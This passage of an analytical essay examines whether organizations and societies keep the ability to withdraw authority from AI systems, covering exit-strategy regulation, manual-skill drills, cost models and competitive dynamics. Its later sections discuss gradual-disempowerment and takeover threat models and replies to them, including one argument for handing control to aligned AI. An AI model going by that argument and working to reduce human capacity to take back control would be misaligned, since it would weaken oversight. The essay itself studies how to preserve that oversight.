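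The PRA expects firms to have a documented exit strategy for each material outsourcing arrangement, covering both stressed and non-stressed exits, and to start planning before they outsource. It has no preferred form of stressed exit, so a firm can bring the work back in-house, move it to another provider or use any other method that keeps important services running. The PRA also expects firms to test their plans for a stressed exit as far as possible.

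In 2019 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed how insurers would cope if a company administering their policies failed. One good practice it found was to ask whether bringing the work back would require more staff, where they would be based, and whether the insurer had the infrastructure they would need. An AI deployer could ask the same questions. Another good practice was a contract term that transfers the provider's employees to the insurer. Such a term would be of little use with an AI provider that has no employees doing the work.

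Both sets of rules are about outside suppliers. A bank that builds and runs its own model could therefore meet every exit requirement for its contracts and still have nobody able to do the work the model does.

### Rules that make suppliers easier to change

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) helps customers leave cloud services. It covers software delivered online and rented computing infrastructure, according to Goodwin's *Navigating the EU Data Act* (2025). Most of its obligations have applied since 12 September 2025, according to *Application of the Data Act*, a timeline from the Belgian telecoms regulator BIPT.

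A provider can't require more than two months' notice before a customer starts to switch. The move must normally take no more than 30 days, during which the provider has to keep the service running and give reasonable help. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months, but it has to justify the delay within 14 working days of the request. The customer can also extend the transition once, and has at least 30 days after it ends to retrieve its data.

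Until 12 January 2027, providers can charge for switching, but no more than the direct cost. From that date, they can't charge for it at all. The customer will still have to pay to test the new model and rebuild its integrations, and the act doesn't rule out early termination penalties.

The customer can take its exportable data, but the provider can withhold data about the internal workings of its service to protect trade secrets. A company leaving an AI provider could therefore probably take its records but not the model. The act gives the company a right to move to another provider of the same type of service or to its own computers, but it doesn't cover moving the work to people.

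The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (April 2025), requires US federal agencies' AI contracts to include terms that keep a change of vendor from becoming too expensive. These terms can cover knowledge transfer, portable data and models, rights to code produced under the contract, and transparent pricing. The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts from the same date.

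M-25-22 excludes AI that forms part of a national security system, so it probably would not have covered Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. It also has no provision for keeping staff who could do the work without AI. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to pause or stop high-impact AI that does not meet minimum standards, according to the National Law Review. An agency could therefore have to stop using a system without having been required to prepare for working without it.

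| Rule | Change of supplier | Return to manual work |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, Article 28 | Firms must plan a move to another provider or in-house | Possible as a contingency measure, not required |
| PRA SS2/21 | One of several acceptable exits | Possible as part of an in-house exit; good practice includes checking staff numbers |
| EU Data Act | Customers have a right to switch | Not covered |
| US memorandum M-25-22 | Contracts must guard against lock-in | Not covered |

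### Practising without the system

Aviation regulators have tried to preserve pilots' manual flying skills. The FAA's safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. It warned that continuous use of autopilot and similar systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and it encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand, for instance when their workload was low.

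A second alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), went further, recommending that airlines encourage pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and potentially whole flights. The captain should decide when this is sensible, based on weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless an airline had scientific evidence for them.

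Both alerts only recommend action, but the FAA added some manual exercises to airlines' mandatory training. One is flying without reliable airspeed readings, which is close to the fault that most of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment handled badly.

It is hard to tell how much practice pilots get as a result. A government audit quoted in Aviation Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016) found that the FAA was "not well positioned" to determine how often airline pilots flew manually. In October 2020, more than three years after the second alert, the FAA notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* proposed a survey to find out how airlines had responded to it. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a broader circular, still recommended manual practice.

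The advice may also give pilots the most practice in skills that need it least. The 2017 alert lists combinations of equipment that pilots can switch off: the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director, which shows how to steer. It does not list the navigation computer, although the pilots Casner and colleagues studied had more trouble keeping track of their position than controlling the aircraft. A benefits office could make the same mistake if it had staff decide cases unaided while software still chose which cases they saw and which documents they read.

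Practice on real work carries some risk. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that European guidance from June 2025 recommends a risk assessment when pilots fly manually. Holding a drill during a quiet period makes it safer but prepares people less well for a crisis. The crew of USS Essex faced a harder test when they went six days without electronic navigation, which was long enough for small errors to add up.

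Hospitals get some practice at working without electronic records, even when they don't plan drills, because the records go offline for maintenance or by accident. Staff then use paper forms and written procedures, which tests whether the forms are in the right place and whether people know who carries results between departments. But these interruptions usually last hours, so staff can postpone routine work and type up the paper records later. They could not do that if an outage lasted months.

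### Keeping part of the work manual

An organization can also permanently assign some of the work to people. Toyota has kept some production lines manual so that workers can rebuild craft knowledge. These lines still make usable parts, so the added cost is the difference between making them by hand and by machine.

The same applies to office work. The organization in the earlier example would spend £1.0m a year to do its work with people and spends £0.2m with an AI system. If people handled a tenth of the cases, their wages would be £100,000 a year. The system might cost £20,000 less to run, so the net cost would be £80,000.

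That money lets the organization keep experienced staff and a procedure that people follow every day, and compare their results with the system's. The organization should choose the manual cases at random, as DWP does with its sample, so that it can compare error rates fairly.

Keeping a tenth of the staff working in parallel with the AI makes it easier to return the work to people, but those staff can't do all of it themselves. Each would have to train nine others, and the service would be short-staffed in the meantime.

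Keeping one or two experts is cheaper, but they may have nothing to practise on, and they can leave, as AccComp's key user did. Experts are a better safeguard if they still handle cases and regularly teach someone else.

### Paying for capacity that sits idle

One objection is that keeping staff on standby gives up the savings automation was meant to bring. If the organization in the example kept its whole team, it would pay £1.0m in wages plus £0.2m for the system, and would have been better off without the AI.

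The objection is right about a full standby team. The usual reply is that a smaller amount of spare capacity, like insurance, can be worth paying for even if it is never used. Whether it is worth the cost depends on how likely a long outage is and how much the practice would help.

Suppose the organization switches its system off for one day a month, and staff who normally do other jobs take over. With 250 working days in a year, 12 days of manual work cost £48,000 in wages. If those staff need a quarter more time, the cost is £60,000, or 7.5% of the £0.8m a year that the system saves, not counting the cost of its errors.

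Now suppose the system fails for 60 working days, and each day without the service costs £20,000 more than a day of manual work. Staff who have practised take over after five days, while those who have not need 55 days to relearn the job. The drills therefore save £1.0m by avoiding 50 days of disruption.

The drills cost £60,000 a year, so they pay for themselves if the yearly chance of such an outage is above 6%, or about one every 17 years. They save an expected £100,000 a year if the chance is 10%, but only £20,000 if it is 2%, in which case the organization would do better on average to take the risk. It might still pay for the drills if losing £1.0m at once would ruin it.

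These figures are invented, and the result depends most on the 50 days. If practice brought the service back only ten days sooner, it would save £200,000, and the yearly chance of an outage would have to be above 30% for the practice to be worth its cost. The FAA's reluctance to set quotas suggests that even in aviation, the evidence does not show how much practice is enough.

The calculation also leaves out planned withdrawal. If drills and parallel work kept the restoration cost low, the organization could justify abandoning a faulty system that it would otherwise have good reason to keep.

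Keeping a reserve of trained people as insurance is least convincing where AI has greatly increased the amount of work being done. If Sankar's figures for planning air strikes are even roughly right, no affordable reserve of planners could keep up the present pace by hand. An organization in that position can plan to do less when the AI is withdrawn. The PRA similarly asks firms to keep disruption to their important services within an "impact tolerance", the most they can accept, and doesn't require everything to continue as normal. A benefits office might plan to process only urgent claims by hand, which would need far fewer trained people.

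### Expiry dates and triggers

Safeguards that preserve the ability to withdraw an AI system's authority don't help if nobody decides to use them. An expiry date forces a decision, because the system loses its authority on a set day unless someone renews it. Managers then have to justify keeping the system, whereas normally someone has to make the case for removing it.

Under memorandum M-25-22, agencies should, where practicable, set "sunset criteria" for ending the use of an AI system. Changes in cost, performance, the agency's needs or the vendor's terms may be reasons to reconsider the system. The memorandum sets no end date, and an agency whose criteria are met has to reconsider the system but does not have to stop using it.

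The PRA similarly expects financial firms, before outsourcing, to define indicators that may trigger an exit if the provider breaches them, and to decide who can activate the exit plan. A manager who set an error limit before the system arrived would find it harder to explain away a breach later, although they could still raise the limit.

Setting dates and triggers for review requires little beyond the reviews themselves, but it works only if the organization could manage without the system when the date arrives. The Post Office could not manage without Horizon, so it kept extending the contract. Reviews can also become a formality.

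A deployer could make expiry easier to carry out by having the system's authority shrink gradually instead of ending all at once. If nobody renewed the authority in time, staff would take over a tenth of the cases the following month and another tenth the month after. The service would keep running, and the managers who missed the renewal date would have to find staff to handle those cases.

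## When one organization can withdraw but all of them together cannot

A firm that keeps trained staff in reserve, or switches its AI system off for one day a month, has costs that a less careful rival avoids. Giving the system up altogether costs much more. Competition could therefore keep every firm in an industry from taking authority back, even if each has the means to do so.

### The argument in steps

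Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something like this could happen to whole societies. They don't assume that AI systems seize power or disobey their makers. Applied to withdrawal, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Firms and governments hand work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better.
2. Any of them could take the work back, but it would lose ground to rivals that did not.
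3. None does so alone, and those that never adopted AI shrink or fail.
4. Meanwhile, institutions adapt. Firms stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take over, and governments come to live on taxes from AI profits instead of wages.
5. People lose the influence they would need to reverse any of this together.

The last step assumes that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this need protects them, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Their closest example is the oil-funded state, which can give less attention to its citizens.

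Competition alone would not stop organizations from withdrawing authority from AI together if a government required all of them to do it. Factory owners competed too, and governments still limited working hours and made them put guards on machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become less willing to impose such rules, because companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, and because governments have foreign rivals of their own.

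The argument therefore depends most on the claim that losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another. The evidence is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing policy and attitudes, but many governments eventually restricted smoking.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models mathematically how the ability to manage without AI might decline. In the model, people who keep that ability have slightly fewer offspring in normal times, but only they reproduce when AI fails. Failures therefore preserve some independent people, though possibly too few to keep AI under control. Much the same could happen to firms. A firm with a good fallback earns a little less each year but gains customers when its rivals' systems go down. It therefore has a reason to keep enough trained people to get through outages,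 but that may be far fewer than it would need to return to manual work permanently.

### Two insurers

Suppose two insurers each make £5m a year in profit with people assessing claims. If only one uses an AI system instead, it can cut its prices and take £3m a year of its rival's profit, though the system's errors cost it £1m a year. If both use one, both cut prices, neither gains customers, and each loses £1m a year to errors.

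| Yearly profit (A / B) | B keeps its system | B withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its system | £4m / £4m | £7m / £2m |
| A withdraws | £2m / £7m | £5m / £5m |

A and B would each earn £5m if both withdrew, instead of the £4m they earn now. But if B keeps its system, A earns £4m by keeping its own and £2m by withdrawing. If B withdraws, A earns £7m by keeping its system and £5m by withdrawing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each earns more by keeping its system whatever the other does, so both stay at £4m.

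Two firms might both withdraw without a law requiring it if they can see what each other does and expect to compete for years. Under those conditions, an insurer that breaks a promise to withdraw gains £2m in the first year, then loses £1m a year once its rival responds. At a 10% discount rate, those losses are worth £10m today, so breaking the promise doesn't pay. Such a promise is much harder to keep among 50 firms, or where nobody can tell who is using AI for what.

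The table also leaves out the restoration cost. Withdrawing together would earn each insurer an extra £1m a year, worth £10m today. As long as bringing back its claims staff costs each insurer less than £10m, both would welcome an agreement to withdraw. If they wait until it costs more, neither would want one, even if somebody offered to enforce it.

### What changes the outcome

Several measures would make withdrawal the better choice for each insurer, whatever the other does:

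| Measure | What happens to an insurer that keeps its system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | It pays a fine of more than £2m a year | Both withdraw |
| Liability | It pays claimants £2.5m a year for harm from errors | Both withdraw |
| Shared standard | It can take only £0.5m from its rival, because most customers insist on the standard | Both withdraw |

Liability works here only because the harm to claimants exceeds £2m. If the harm were £1m, both insurers would pay the compensation, keep their systems and earn £3m each. The figures also exclude restoration costs, which would raise the fine or compensation needed.

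None of these measures would work well if a foreign insurer exempt from them could sell to the same customers. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason people have to get around it.

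No higher authority can fine countries, so they would need an agreement that each could check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each nation might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their military systems. It might do so even if it doesn't trust those people, because it fears fully autonomous weapons more.

If the insurers withdrew together, their prices would go back up, so customers would gain only if the system's errors had been costing them more than the lower prices saved. An agreement between competitors to give up a cheaper way of working can also look a lot like a cartel.

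### Replies to the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply would start with the many points of leverage at deployment that they describe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. In the example, a regulator could act through insurance licences, courts through compensation, and customers through their choice of insurer, all without stopping AI research. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be done. But each insurer is also one of those points of leverage, and each keeps its system, so somebody still has to get the insurers to act together.

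In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor for AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander says the most important adopters of AI are the AI companies, the government and the military. All three have determined rivals, and ordinary regulators have little power over how they use AI. If he is right that control measures mainly buy time, any agreement to limit delegation has to come early.

The two camps agree on some of this. AI 2027 is a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project in which progress speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the scenario's authors and Narayanan and Kapoor all oppose giving AI autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making. They also agree that governments can help solve coordination problems. The AI 2027 authors add that handing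 over important decisions might make sense later, if someone has rigorously shown that the AI is aligned or adequately controlled.

A rule against delegating is easier to keep than an agreement to withdraw, because nobody has adapted to the AI yet. But this rule covers extreme cases, and an organization can also come to depend on an ordinary claims system that nobody considered critical. Both camps also expect deployment to build resilience, as defenders learn to use AI against threats such as cyberattacks. This resilience makes AI harder to give up, because a defender that stopped using it would face attackers who still used it.

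In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He expects people to notice, organize and fight back, as English textile workers did by breaking machines in 1811–12 and American screenwriters did by striking in 2023, partly over AI. He also expects countries to diverge instead of all losing control in the same way.

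History gives reason to expect conflict, but not necessarily success. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and that people whose jobs depend on AI could form a powerful bloc in its defence. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a model in which competition between AIs can let people keep the whole value of their cooperation, but that value falls to zero as AI stops depending on them. If so, workers have the most power to force a withdrawal early, when the harm may still be hard to see.

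*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes two other objections. A gradual loss of influence gives people time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with AI's help. Refusing to hand control to aligned AI could also be a grave mistake, because such AI might govern better than selfish or incompetent people.

Time helps only if people act before restoration becomes too difficult, and AccComp's managers saw no problem for years. The point about aligned AI concerns whether people should want to withdraw authority, not whether they could. Even someone who favoured handing over control would have reason to keep the ability to take it back, in case the AI turned out not to be aligned.

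*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Neither dependence nor a temporary loss of control is enough. The Post Office's long struggle to replace Horizon, for example, falls far short of this definition.

### Withdrawals that covered a whole industry

When regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, no airline could gain an advantage by flying the plane while others parked theirs, so the main incentive to resist the grounding disappeared. Airlines that owned many of the planes were still at a disadvantage to those that owned few or none.

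The grounding was easier because the danger was obvious after two crashes, a few regulators had clear power to stop the flights, and an airline cannot fly a banned aircraft in secret. If a claims system underpaid thousands of people by small amounts, the fault would be much harder to notice, and a firm could keep using the system in secret after a ban. The grounding also applied to only one faulty type of aircraft and did not require airlines to manage without autopilots.

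Other collective withdrawals are weaker tests of the argument. Withdrawing a drug from the market takes it from every doctor at once, but doctors usually have other treatments to offer. Several American cities banned facial recognition, but their police forces hardly compete with one another.

Jedlička describes how Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railways that used different track widths. A railway gains from using the same width as its neighbours, so it has little reason to cheat once everyone has settled on one, whereas each of the two insurers would gain from cheating.

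These cases are good evidence that authorities can remove a particular product from everyone at once, at least when users have an alternative. However, none of them involved a whole industry returning automated work to people.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing that development. The employees describe the same problem the insurers face, though the stakes differ.

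Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. Endorsing it required little of them. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) says the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to doing so together.

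Competition law was another obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation, raising problems under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection. According to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, a lawsuit has already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. A government that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid this problem because the companies would not need to make an agreement.

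The accord the companies signed on 29 September is voluntary. It commits them to internal controls and independent assessments of their safety practices, but not to a slower pace. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety thinks this agreement to meet could matter most, if it works as the antitrust waiver Amodei had said the companies would need.

These events support Kulveit and colleagues' description of the pressure, since the companies said they could not easily slow down alone. But OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work on their own after serious incidents, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. A slowdown is also a much smaller step than withdrawal, because customers would wait longer for better models but keep the ones their work already depends on.

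### When many users depend on the same provider

Many organizations use models from the same few companies, so a single decision can take a system away from every organization that uses it, as happened with Claude Fable 5.

A cut-off of this kind removes part of the competitive problem, because rivals that use the same provider lose its model together. But it makes the work harder to continue. Suppose 100 insurers each need ten assessors to handle claims without the model, and 200 trained assessors are looking for work. One insurer could hire its ten within weeks. If all 100 tried at once, they would be 800 short. Moving to another model has a similar limit. If a provider with half the market shut down, the others would need twice their capacity to serve everyone. A bank that has tested its exit plan still doesn't know whether the plan would work if every other bank used the same one in the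 same week.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the more extreme prediction that essential infrastructure and markets will eventually be so entangled with AI that removing it would risk collapse. Once AI sets the pace of business, people need more AI just to keep up. The paper compares AI to power grids, which nobody could shut off without immense harm. Yet few people feel they have lost control of society to the power grid. A grid doesn't decide whose insurance claim to pay, so people can depend on it completely and still make those decisions themselves.

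A government can also stop a harmful model more easily when there are few providers. If the danger allowed any delay, the government could limit the disruption by cutting users off in stages. It could start with those that could most easily manage without the model, and wait to cut off hospitals and benefit offices until they had found a replacement or enough staff.
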